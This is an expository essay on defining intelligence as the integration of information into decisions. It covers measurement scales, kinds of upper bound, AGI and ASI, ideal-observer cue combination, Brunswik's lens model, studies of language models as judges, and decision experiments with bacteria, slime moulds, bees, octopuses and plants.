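# Defining intelligence as the integration of information into decisions, and whether intelligence has an upper bound

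## What intelligence and an upper bound can mean

People call one another, many animals and now some machines intelligent when they solve problems, learn from experience or act sensibly in unfamiliar circumstances. Psychologists have tested for intelligence since the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the mid-twentieth, but neither field has agreed on what it is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI).

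Progress in AI has made it a practical question whether intelligence has an upper bound and, if so, how far above human intelligence that bound lies. The answer depends in part on how we define and measure intelligence. For example, a school test with a fixed number of questions has a maximum score, while a measure such as money earned has no maximum.

One way to define intelligence is by how well a system combines diverse information in its decisions. We can call this the "integration definition", though its exact wording has no known single author. It makes intelligence a matter of degree, and because it doesn't require a brain or language, it can in principle apply to an insect, a person or a computer program.

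### The parts of the integration definition

In *How do you define intelligence in the context of behaviour?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) put that question to 13 neuroscientists. One of them, Alison Barth, gave the example of a hungry cockroach. In her view, a cockroach that simply goes after food does not yet show intelligence, but one that wants the food, sees a person and holds back does, because it settles a conflict between competing inputs in an order of priority that depends on learning. The cockroach combines two sources of information, its hunger and the sight of a person, by weighing one against the other. Holding back is the decision, and survival is a plausible standard for judging whether that decision is good.

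Each of these parts, including the sources of information, leaves something open. A person who puts on glasses receives better information and makes better decisions, but nobody would call that a gain in intelligence. To compare two systems fairly, we have to give both the same information or correct for the difference. This is fairly easy with two people taking an exam and much harder with a bat and a bee.

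Combining information raises a different difficulty, because observers rarely see it happen. Hochberg (2024) points out in *A Theory of Intelligences* that a computer with stored solutions to every possible goal would not need to reason. It would only look up answers, yet it would make the same choices as a system that combined information perfectly. If behaviour is all that matters, the computer counts as intelligent. This is rarely a problem in practice. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion combinations, and three hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no finite machine can store an answer for each. A system that decides well on that much information must be combining it somehow.

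Because the definition requires decisions, it excludes an encyclopaedia, which holds more diverse information than any person but does nothing with it. This requirement also separates intelligence from consciousness. The definition is easy to confuse with Integrated Information Theory, which has a similar name but is a theory of consciousness. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) states that the two subjects call for measures with similar mathematical structure, but that a measure of intelligence implies nothing about experience.

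The standard for a good decision is the hardest part. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, describes a choice by listing the available actions, the possible states of the world, and the value of each action in each state. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing the weather, and the harvests are worth the following amounts.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
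|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Maize | 7 | 3 |
| Millet | 4 | 4 |

The farmer puts the chance of a wet year at 70%. A Bayesian maximises the probability-weighted average value and so plants rice (7.0, against 5.8 for maize and 4.0 for millet). A follower of the maximin rule considers only each crop's worst case and plants millet, which never yields less than 4. A follower of the minimax-regret rule compares each crop with the best one for the same weather and picks the crop whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. That shortfall is 4 for rice, 6 for millet and 3 for maize, so this farmer plants maize. All three combine the same information correctly but make different decisions.

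Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that decision theory ranks none of these rules as more intelligent than the others. The only agreement is that dominated actions should be rejected. For example, nobody should plant a crop worth 6 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, since maize is worth more in both. Dominitz and Manski place intelligence in an earlier step, working out which states of the world are realistic possibilities. Ruling out too much leads to what they call "incredible certitude", while ruling out too little throws away credible information. This fits the integration definition well, since much of combining information is working out which possibilities it leaves open. They admit, however, that this only shifts the vagueness to the word "realistic". Anyone scoring decisions still has to choose a standard, and that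 choice can change who scores highest.

### Relatives and rivals

Spearman (1923), in *The Nature of 'Intelligence' and the Principles of Cognition*, traces the idea to the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1897 analysed the feats for which people are considered intelligent in everyday life. Ebbinghaus concluded that these feats always consist in bringing many independent impressions together into a meaningful or purposeful whole, and he summed up intelligence as "combination". He then built a test on this idea, in which people fill in the missing words or syllables in a passage of prose. Spearman reports that, a quarter of a century later, no other single test agreed better with judgements of intelligence made by other means. A contributor to the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement* similarly reported that tasks which require people to select and weight elements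 and to consider many things together gave better results for their cost.

Of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, the psychologist J. Peterson's is the closest to defining intelligence as the integration of information into decisions. It describes intelligence as a biological mechanism that brings together the effects of many stimuli and gives them "a somewhat unified effect in behavior". Worldcrunch reports that Paco Calvo, who heads the Minimal Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Murcia, names three minimum signs of an intelligent being, which he applies even to plants: it integrates the stimuli of the moment into a response, it anticipates, and it pursues a goal. The last two fill gaps in the integration definition, because anticipation adds information about the future and a goal supplies a standard for the decision.

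David Wechsler, who developed widely used intelligence tests, defined intelligence as the "aggregate or global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's surroundings. His definition only loosely resembles the integration definition, because it describes several abilities working together as one capacity rather than pieces of information being brought together.

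Hochberg, a biologist, comes closest to a formula. He likens intelligence to a calculus that differentiates, correlates and integrates information in pursuit of a goal. He distinguishes solving, which reduces uncertainty at each step, from planning, which picks the sequence of steps. The solving score is the share of the available information that the system gains at each step, averaged over the steps. A system that gained 2 of 4 available units, then 3 of 3, then 1 of 2 would score (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67. The overall score is solving × (α + β × planning), where α and β are positive weights that add up to 1.

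Spearman objected to Ebbinghaus that skill at combining information in one subject need not carry over to another. For example, a person with a powerful imagination for chess may have little for music. The objection applies to the whole group, because speaking of "the" ability to combine information assumes that it is a single ability, which only evidence can establish.

Three other families of definition compete with this one.

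- **General mental ability.** A statement with 52 expert signatories describes intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. Psychologists operationalise it, that is, turn it into a measuring procedure, with batteries of tests whose positive correlations they summarise in a general factor, *g*. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that such definitions merely list examples, and they prefer a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal.
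- **Goal achievement across environments.** Legg and Hutter distilled their collection into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the Legg–Hutter score is the mathematical version. Only results count here, and how the agent arrived at them drops out.
- **Efficiency of learning.** The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains from given experience and prior knowledge. A system that owes its skill to enormous amounts of practice gets little credit for it.

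These families lead to very different conclusions about a frozen language model. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers correctly in some field but can learn nothing more, because its internal settings are fixed and its computation is fully deterministic. The paper still counts the model as intelligent in that field and treats learning as a separate dimension. The integration definition also counts it as intelligent, provided that it combines the information in each question. Chollet's measure has nothing to score in a system that cannot acquire new skills.

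### What a spectrum requires

Placing animals, people and machines on one spectrum of intelligence means making a claim about measurement, and that claim can be modest or strong.

| Scale | What it has | Everyday case | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | An order | Places in a race | A is more intelligent than B |
| Interval | An order and equal units | Temperature in Celsius | A leads B by as much as B leads C |
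| Ratio | An order, equal units and a true zero | Length | A is twice as intelligent as B |

Most everyday talk about intelligence only requires a ranking from less to more intelligent. But the shape of a curve on a graph of AI progress is meaningful only if one unit represents the same difference in intelligence everywhere on the scale. IQ scores do not clearly meet that condition, since test makers derive them from how a person ranks among people of the same age. IQ scores also have no true zero, so an IQ of 140 does not mean that a person is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

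To say that one system is "ten times as intelligent" as another, we need to know where zero intelligence lies, and that is disputed. Barth is willing to say that a single-celled alga, which has no neurons, makes a decision when it swims towards light, but for her intelligence begins where inputs compete. Calvo likewise suspects that a plant is merely automatic if it always responds to light in the same way. The integration definition suggests the same starting point, since a system with one source of information has nothing to combine. But *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* extends its continuum down to rocks, and Hochberg finds a minimal form of intelligence in minerals that settle into a crystal.

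On a single task, one can set the zero of a scale by convention. Suppose 70% of days are dry, so always predicting a dry day is right 70% of the time, and the best possible use of the available information would raise that to 90%. If these two results are scored 0 and 1, a forecaster who is right on 85% of days scores 0.75. This score is clear, but it applies only to this task.

Considering several tasks raises the question of whether intelligence has one dimension or many. Some of the neuroscientists Cashin-Garbutt and Kim interviewed reject a common ranking of species. Dmitriy Aronov holds that animals are equally intelligent because they are equally good at surviving in their own niches. In AI research, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes an earlier Google DeepMind framework, Levels of AGI, that treats intelligence as both continuous and multidimensional.

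Agents can still be ranked when intelligence has several dimensions, but the ranking depends on how an evaluator weights those dimensions, and the scores don't determine the weights. If agent A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6, then A leads by 0.60 to 0.55 with equal weights. With a weight of one quarter on the first task and three quarters on the second, B leads by 0.575 to 0.45. The agents tie when the first task has a weight of 3/7, about 43%, and A leads at any higher weight.

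Changing the units of a score can also reverse the overall ranking. If we replace the scores on the first task with their square roots, A stays ahead of B on that task, but the spacing changes. A now has about 0.95 and B about 0.71, and with equal weights B leads overall by 0.65 to 0.62. Averaging scores therefore assumes equal units, even when the goal is only to rank agents. Some comparisons hold under any choice of weights. An agent with 0.95 and 0.7, for example, beats both A and B because it scores higher on each task. When two minds are very unequal, one may often lead on every task in this way, which makes them easy to compare.

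Hochberg concedes the point for his own theory, writing that the "arbitrariness of component weighting" hinders any definition with several factors. He compares a smart method that gives a wrong answer with a dumb method that happens to give the right one. Which of the two an examiner prefers depends on whether the examiner is grading the answer, as on a multiple-choice test, or the reasoning.

### Four kinds of upper bound

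People who argue over a ceiling on intelligence may have quite different limits in mind.

**The maximum of the measure** is the highest value that a definition of intelligence allows. A pupil cannot score above 100 on a 100-point mathematics test, however much she knows. Similarly, Hochberg's solving score reaches its maximum of 1 when a system has gained all the information available at every step. Such a maximum may reflect a real limit or only the evaluator's choice of scale.

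**The best possible performance** is the best result that any agent could achieve on a given task with the information available. Nobody can call the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. Dominitz and Manski give a less obvious example, a yes-or-no survey in which 40% of people do not respond and half of those who do say yes. The true share of yes answers in the population may be anything from 30% (if all nonrespondents would say no) to 70% (if all would say yes). A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow that range, and even a cleverer statistician could narrow it only with a different type of data or with assumptions about the nonrespondents.

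How much better than humans an intelligence could perform varies from task to task. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives two reasons there may be little room for improvement. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

**A resource limit** is the most that a system can achieve with finite time, memory, energy or matter. A chess player plays worse with one minute left on the clock than with an hour. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* examines whether physics sets a hard limit to intelligence built from neurons. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes the limit in its definition of intelligence, as a capacity that must always be considered together with finite energy, time and memory. Unlike the odds of a coin toss, a resource limit can be raised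 with more time or a bigger machine, at least until it reaches a physical limit.

**Diminishing returns** means that each equal increase in intelligence improves results less than the one before. A driver who plans the trip to work better may save ten minutes, but once the route is within a minute of the fastest one, further planning can save at most a minute. Gains run out in this case because the trip has a shortest possible time. In other cases, gains can keep shrinking without running out. If results grow with the logarithm of intelligence, each tenfold increase in intelligence improves results by the same amount, so each further improvement takes a larger increase in intelligence, but results have no upper limit. Shrinking gains are therefore not enough to show that gains will stop.

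A system can be close to one of these limits and far from another. A child who never loses at tic-tac-toe plays that game as well as possible but would score very low on any broad measure of intelligence. Someone who guesses coin tosses also does as well as possible, but scores only half the maximum. A chess program on an old telephone may use all the memory and time it has and still play far from perfectly.

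### AGI and ASI

Two terms from AI research refer to regions of the supposed scale of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far above human level on virtually all of them. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg coined the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that a writer named Gubrud had already coined it.

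Researchers disagree about what "human level" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds several targets in the forecasting literature, including a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person and a certain effect on the economy and society at large. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as its standard and adapts human tests in ten cognitive domains. It gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, with very uneven profiles that were strong on knowledge and weak on long-term memory. Newer models have since overtaken both. The scale measures the distance to AGI, so its maximum is the level of a well-educated adult. A system could reach that maximum without being near any other limit, and the scale cannot represent ASI.

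Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use a much longer scale in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They define an ASI as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and place AGI and ASI on a continuum that ends with a theoretical agent defined exactly in mathematics. They do not take ASI to be omnipotent, and write that even if progress continues far beyond the human level, it is not certain that such a system could cure ageing or restore the planet's climate.

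## Combining several cues into one judgement

We can directly measure how well a system combines information by giving it a few pieces of information and comparing its performance with that of an ideal observer. Psychologists call these pieces cues, because each bears on a judgement without settling it. An ideal observer is a calculated decision-maker that uses the available information as well as possible, so its accuracy is the best possible on the task.

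### The ideal observer

Suppose a woman wants to judge the height of a small ridge that she can both see and touch. If she judged it many times by sight alone, her estimates would have a standard deviation of 3 mm. By touch alone, the standard deviation would be 4 mm. Assume that neither sense consistently overestimates or underestimates the height, and that the errors of the two senses are independent.

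She can combine the two estimates by giving sight a weight *w* and touch the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard deviation, and the variance of her combined estimate is

*w*² × 9 + (1 − *w*)² × 16

The combined variance is 9 with all the weight on sight and 16 with all the weight on touch. It is lowest where the slope of the curve is zero, which happens when 9*w* = 16(1 − *w*). This gives a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, for sight and 0.36 for touch. In general, the ideal weight of each cue is proportional to the inverse of its variance, so a more reliable cue counts for more. With these weights, the combined variance is 5.76 and the standard deviation is 2.4 mm, smaller than for either sense alone. If the ridge looks 56 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, her best estimate is 54.6 mm.

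When the errors follow a normal distribution and she has no prior reason to expect one height over another, no other unbiased method is more accurate than this simple average, though cruder methods are nearly as accurate.

| Method | Weight on sight | Weight on touch | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch alone | 0 | 1 | 4.0 mm |
| Sight alone | 1 | 0 | 3.0 mm |
| Ideal weights, wrong way round | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 mm |
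| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 mm |
| Ideal weights | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.4 mm |

Someone who combines two senses but gives more weight to the less reliable one can still judge more accurately than someone who uses only the more reliable one. Most of the gain comes from using both cues at all, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes a person who weights them perfectly from one who weights them carelessly.

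Adding cues brings diminishing returns. Ten independent cues, each as good as sight, would reduce the standard deviation from 3 mm to about 0.95 mm, and a hundred would reduce it to 0.3 mm. As long as the errors are independent, adding more cues would keep reducing the standard deviation toward zero. But if the errors of every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation could not fall below 1.5 mm however many cues the observer had, because averaging does not remove errors that the cues share.

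In 2002, two vision scientists published a test of how close people come to this ideal. Four observers judged which of two ridges, presented one after the other, was taller. They saw each ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between thumb and forefinger through devices that pushed back against their fingers. The standard ridge was 55 mm tall, and each presentation lasted one second. The researchers could scatter the dots to make sight less reliable without affecting touch.

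The researchers first tested each sense separately. By touch, the observers needed two ridges to differ in height by about 8.5% to pick the taller one 84% of the time. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% with a clear picture and 20% with the noisiest one. With these thresholds, the formula gives an ideal weight on sight of about 0.82 for the clear picture and 0.15 for the noisiest.

Next, the observers used both senses, and on some trials the ridge they saw differed in height from the ridge they felt by up to 6 mm. The researchers looked for the ordinary ridge that seemed just as tall as this conflicting one. The closer its height was to the seen height, the more the observer was relying on sight rather than touch. The observers' weights were close to ideal at each level of noise. Their precision with both senses was also close to the prediction, though this is weaker evidence where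 one sense is much better than the other. With the clear picture, for example, adding touch should improve the threshold only from 4% to about 3.6%.

The observers got no feedback, and the noise changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted their weights within a second. None of them had noticed that the two senses were in conflict. The sample was only four people, and the conflicts never exceeded 11% of the height. When sight and touch disagree greatly, ignoring one can be better than averaging them. Within these limits, ordinary people integrate two cues about as well as possible, so a superior intelligence given the same cues could do almost no better.

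### Brunswik's lens model

An admissions officer who predicts students' grades from their school marks, a test score and an interview faces a harder problem. Nobody can tell her exactly how reliable each cue is, and she learns the outcome only a year later. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described such judgements with a lens model, in which a person sees the outcome only through a set of cues. Researchers turned the model into an equation in 1964. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) sets out the equation and applies it to five decades of experiments.

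The researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the students' actual grades as well as possible, and the other predicts the officer's judgements. Her accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between her judgements and the actual grades:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term on the right is built from a correlation.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the grades | 0.8 |
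| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the officer's judgements, and so how consistently she applies her own weights | 0.8 |
| G | How closely the predictions of the two weighted sums agree | 0.9 |
| C | How far her departures from her own weighted sum agree with what the best weighted sum misses in the grades | 0.1 |

With the example values, G·Re·Rs is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576. Both square roots are 0.6, so the rest of the equation adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036, which brings her accuracy to about 0.61. If she learned the ideal weights but stayed equally inconsistent, her accuracy would rise to about 0.68. If she kept her imperfect weights but applied them the same way every time, it would rise to 0.72. So in this example, she would gain more from consistency than from a better understanding of the cues.

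If she had both, G and Rs would equal 1, the part with C would vanish, and her accuracy would equal Re, or 0.8. No person or machine can do better with a weighted sum of these three cues, because such a sum cannot capture the rest of the variation in grades. She can exceed Re only through C. For instance, she may notice in the interview that an applicant is ill, which the researcher did not record, or she may know that a high test score means something different when school marks are low. Having more information or a better formula in this way raises the limit on her accuracy, but she still cannot predict grades more accurately than everything she knows allows.

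Karelaia and Hogarth applied the equation to 259 judgement tasks from 78 works published between 1954 and 2006, with almost 320,000 judgements in total. (Their journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), has 249 tasks.) On average, Re was 0.79, Rs 0.80, G 0.81 and C 0.05, and accuracy was 0.55. People were therefore a good deal less accurate than the cues allowed, partly because they weighted the cues wrongly and partly because they applied their own weights inconsistently. They did no worse on either count when the outcome was harder to predict, and their accuracy fell mainly because the cues allowed less accuracy in those tasks.

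More cues made people worse at weighting them. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. People were most accurate when all the cues deserved equal weight, averaging 0.66, and least accurate when a single cue outweighed all the others combined, averaging 0.51. The researchers suggest that people expect the world to be simple and use a strategy that fits that expectation. Practice helped, and so did information about how the cues relate to the outcome, but learning the outcome of each judgement gave no clear benefit.

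These averages are somewhat uncertain. Unlike most decisions in daily life, most of the laboratory tasks had only two or three cues, which were often unrelated to one another. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier summaries of this research did not properly correct for flaws such as measurement error. Since random measurement error usually weakens correlations, people may be somewhat more accurate than the raw figures suggest.

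### Experts against formulas

The lens model can also be used to compare a judge with a formula fitted to her own judgements. The formula adds no knowledge about the cues, but it applies her rule consistently. Its accuracy is G × Re, which averaged 0.64 in the data of Karelaia and Hogarth, against 0.55 for the people themselves. The comparison slightly favours the formulas because they were not tested on new cases. Still, the gap suggests that many people would judge better if they applied their own rules consistently.

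Formulas can also come from records of actual outcomes. The best-known comparison of such formulas with experts is a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

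Formulas seem to do less well in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes from a limited number of studies that such rules are rarely better than doctors' own judgement. No rule in these comparisons both missed fewer cases of disease and correctly cleared more healthy people than doctors did. A rule that did better on one measure usually did worse on the other, so whether the rule or the doctor was better depended on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to treat a healthy person for one. The review compared doctors with rules used alone, and a doctor who uses a rule as an aid may outperform both.

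One plausible reason for the difference is that a doctor at the bedside has more information than the rule does. She can see how a patient moves, ask another question and notice a symptom that the rule leaves out. The lens-model data fit this explanation. In tasks with more than three cues, people reached an average accuracy of 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves, but only 0.46 when the researchers gave them the values. Replacing people with formulas also had a smaller advantage when people had to work out the cues themselves.

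People classed as experts in the studies were not significantly more accurate than novices. They were more consistent once Karelaia and Hogarth corrected for differences between the tasks, but they were no better at matching the ideal weights. These results suggest that knowing a field well is different from being good at combining cues about it.

### How many variables people can combine

A weighted sum is an easy way to integrate cues, because a person can take one cue at a time and keep a running total. This is impossible when the meaning of each cue depends on the others. Suppose people prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Describing this pattern requires considering freshness and flavour together. If icing changes how much flavour affects the preference, three variables have to be considered together, and so on.

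In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues used problems of this kind to find how many variables people can process at once. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), 30 academics received bar graphs and incomplete descriptions of how several variables interact, and had to complete the descriptions to match the graphs. The researchers chose people used to reading such data, so that inexperience would not explain any failures. In the crucial comparisons, they also kept the amount of text and the number of bars as constant as they could, so that harder problems differed mainly in how many variables people had to consider at once.

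Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on problems with four interacting variables than on problems with three. With five, they did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues conclude that four variables are about the limit.

This limit comes from the limited resources of the unaided human mind. In an earlier interview with the University of Queensland (1998), Halford said that overloaded decision-makers typically have all the knowledge and skill they need, but fail because they must integrate too much information in a single decision. People can get around the limit by treating several variables as one, as a doctor does when she calls a group of symptoms "flu", or by working through the combinations on paper. A short computer program can easily handle five interacting variables if it is given the rule. We can therefore infer little from the limit about how far intelligence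 in general can go, but it shows a dimension on which people are far from any ceiling.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have recently begun giving language models the same kinds of tests. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The models received each problem as text, as an image or as both. The researchers used the models' errors with text alone and with images alone to calculate how accurate an ideal combination of the two answers would be.

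The best models made errors as small as people's or smaller, but adding a second cue did not reliably help. Llama-4 Maverick did best with both cues on all three tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved on two of the three. GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect with text but did not integrate the images efficiently. An ideal observer with almost perfect text would have given the image almost no weight. A model can therefore be very accurate because it reads one cue well, and still integrate badly. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, and newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results show how a few systems performed under those conditions in 2025 rather than what language models can do.

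Their overall score shows how hard it is to set a fixed maximum for integration. A third of it compares a model's error with that of the ideal combination, and a model can score above 1 on this part because the "ideal" combines only the model's two separate answers, not all the information in the text and the image. A model that sees both at once may find information that neither separate answer contained.

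Researchers can only infer which cues people used from their judgements, but they can also examine a language model's internal states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) adds another lens to Brunswik's model to describe this case. A language model first encodes the cues of a text in its internal states and then converts these states into an answer, and information can be lost at either step. Laubrock asked six models, before and after the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, whether German texts came from a person or from an AI. Simple statistical classifiers could tell the two apart from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In the lens equation, a model that does this has a high Re, because its internal states contain the cues, but a G below zero.

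On average, the further training made the answers worse at separating the two kinds of text. It also changed how the models used a stated base rate. An ideal observer told that 80% of the texts come from an AI, rather than 50%, would quadruple its odds that a text came from an AI, whatever the text looked like. The raw models adjusted their odds by too little, and most of the assistants by too much. The training improved a different judgement, whether a statement containing a negation is true. Every model's internal states separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several raw models failed to use this in their answers until they were trained further.

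The same gap appears in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which uses 500 scenarios to test separately whether a model can identify a cue and whether that cue changes its judgement. Models could often do one without the other. Their use of cues also changed with how the information was presented, so a single test doesn't measure a fixed ability. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), models compared two items on a numerical quantity, in questions like which of two rivers is longer. A formula using three superficial cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own estimates of the two values did, while the reverse was true for larger models.

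These findings support the definition's emphasis on decisions, since a test of knowledge alone would miss such failures. But they make it harder to say how intelligent a model is, because a modest change in training can improve one judgement and reverse another. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news examples to a model's training data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages.

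### What perfect integration leaves out

A pocket calculator can multiply the seen height by 0.64 and the felt height by 0.36 and add the results. Neither a person nor a superintelligence could do better with the same two estimates, because this is the best possible way to combine them. Nobody would conclude that the calculator is as intelligent as either. If the integration definition means only that a system combines the cues it receives as well as possible, it cannot be used to rank minds, because very simple devices meet it as well as any mind could.

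The calculator also shows why integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, measures something other than the integration of cues into decisions. Its quantity, phi, measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A circuit whose signals run only forward from two inputs to one output has a phi of zero, even if it weights two cues perfectly. A large grid of simple logic gates can have a high phi without making any useful decision.

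A defender of the definition can reply that it refers to *diverse* information, and that the calculator succeeds only because someone else chose the two cues, estimated their reliability and derived the weights. If the room goes dark, a person relies more on touch within a second, while the calculator still gives sight a weight of 0.64. So the breadth of information a system can use and the novelty of the decisions it can make must also count. This reply seems right, but it makes the definition much harder to turn into a measurement.

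To measure breadth, a tester has to decide what counts as different information. Two thermometers in the same room give two readings but hardly any more information than one. A fair count would credit each cue only with what it adds to the others, and that depends on the decision. The tester also needs to define an ideal observer for every problem. This is easy for judging the height of a ridge, where the errors are known, but close to impossible for choosing a career, where nobody knows the true probabilities and people disagree about what counts as a good result.

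Even in simple tests, it matters what a model's judgements are compared with. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to compare the weights that language models give to cues with the weights that organisations use. An organisation may want a close match, but if the organisation's weights are poor, the model will copy its mistakes. Measuring how good the decisions are therefore requires comparing them with actual outcomes.

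Establishing that a task is new to a system requires a record of what the system has already encountered. For a person, this would include schooling and work. For a language model, it would include the text it learned from and any rules its designers built in. Laubrock's study shows the effort involved. He used chat messages that students had written for the study and never published, and local newspaper articles that, as far as he knew, did not exist in digital form. This rules out a model remembering those particular texts, but it does not make the task of telling human from machine writing new to the model.

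With these conditions met, a tester could score a system by the share of the possible gain from integration that it achieves. In the ridge example, sight alone gives a variance of 9, and the ideal weights give 5.76, a reduction of 3.24. Equal weights give 6.25, a reduction of 2.75, which is about 85% of the possible gain. The tester could then increase the number of interacting cues, hide the rule that connects them to the outcome, and let each system learn it from examples. Systems that all score near 100% with two cues may differ widely with five or ten.

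The maximum score on each such problem is 100%, but the definition doesn't limit how many cues a problem may have. The practical limit is the number of examples needed, because the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable, as it does for a computer that stores every answer. If the rule is arbitrary, a system has to see nearly every combination to learn it, and being more intelligent doesn't help. If the rule has some pattern, a system that finds it can learn from far fewer examples, so a more intelligent system can still do better than a less intelligent one.

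## Comparing animals, plants and brains

A psychologist can compare two people's judgements by giving them the same cues, but this method does not work for a person and a bacterium because they share hardly any senses, goals or ways of responding. To place both on one scale, researchers need either a task that every organism can attempt or a physical property, such as the number of nerve cells, to use as a proxy for intelligence. They have tried both approaches, with limited success.

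### Four decisions

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims towards some chemicals and away from others. In 1974, Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso offered bacteria a fine tube containing both an attractant and a repellent. The bacteria gathered in the tube if the attractant was present at the more effective concentration, so they combined two conflicting pieces of information in one response. But a bacterium can do little more than swim straight on or tumble into a new direction, and evolution has largely fixed how strongly it responds to each chemical.

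The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell without neurons. It creeps towards food and avoids bright light, which can damage it. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman let slime moulds choose between a weak oat mixture in the dark and a richer one in the light. The moulds chose each about equally often, so the extra food roughly made up for the light. When the researchers made the lit food much richer, the moulds preferred it.

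Latty and Beekman then added a third option, an even weaker mixture in the dark. The moulds rarely chose it over the better dark food, but its presence made them choose the original dark food roughly three times as often as the lit food. An ideal decision-maker would ignore a poor option unless it carried information about the others. People make similar mistakes when a shop puts an overpriced product beside the one it wants to sell. The slime mould seems to compare options with one another instead of giving each a fixed value.

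Honeybees can learn a rule and apply it to things they have never seen. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a colour at the entrance and then had to choose between two colours at the fork, with sugar water behind the one that matched. When the researchers replaced the colours with new striped patterns, the bees still chose the match well above chance. Bees trained on smells also applied the rule to colours. To succeed, a bee has to combine its memory of the entrance with what it sees at the fork, because no single colour or pattern is always right.

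The octopus has to combine information from a nervous system spread through its body. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, summarise a 2023 meeting hosted by the US National Science Foundation on intelligent behaviour in species from flies to humans. They describe a Y-shaped maze that an octopus explores with one arm. Octopuses learned to use the texture of the entry tube, rough or smooth, to send the arm to the side that held food. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its central nervous system, and even a severed arm can make movements like those of an intact one. In another experiment, octopuses used sight to guide an arm, so the brain and the arms evidently work together on some decisions.

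Octopuses also adjust their behaviour in the wild. Observers have seen *Octopus vulgaris* switch to hunting at night to avoid a predator that was active by day. It apparently did not switch when nearby predators hunted both by day and by night, which would have made switching of little use.

All four organisms combine information to make decisions, so all meet the integration definition to some degree. The bee can apply what it has learned to a much wider range of new cases than the bacterium can. But nobody gave all four the same problem, so these experiments support only a rough ranking.

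### Whether plants and single cells qualify

A Venus flytrap normally closes when something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds. It stores a trace of the first touch and combines it with the second, so most raindrops don't make it close. Few people would call this intelligent, because the response is always the same.

Evidence that plants learn would make a stronger case. In 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light and grew towards where the breeze predicted light would be. In 2020, Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and measured them without knowing how each had been trained. He found no evidence of learning. Gagliano and her colleagues dispute that his experiment was a fair replication, but the evidence for their claim is still weak.

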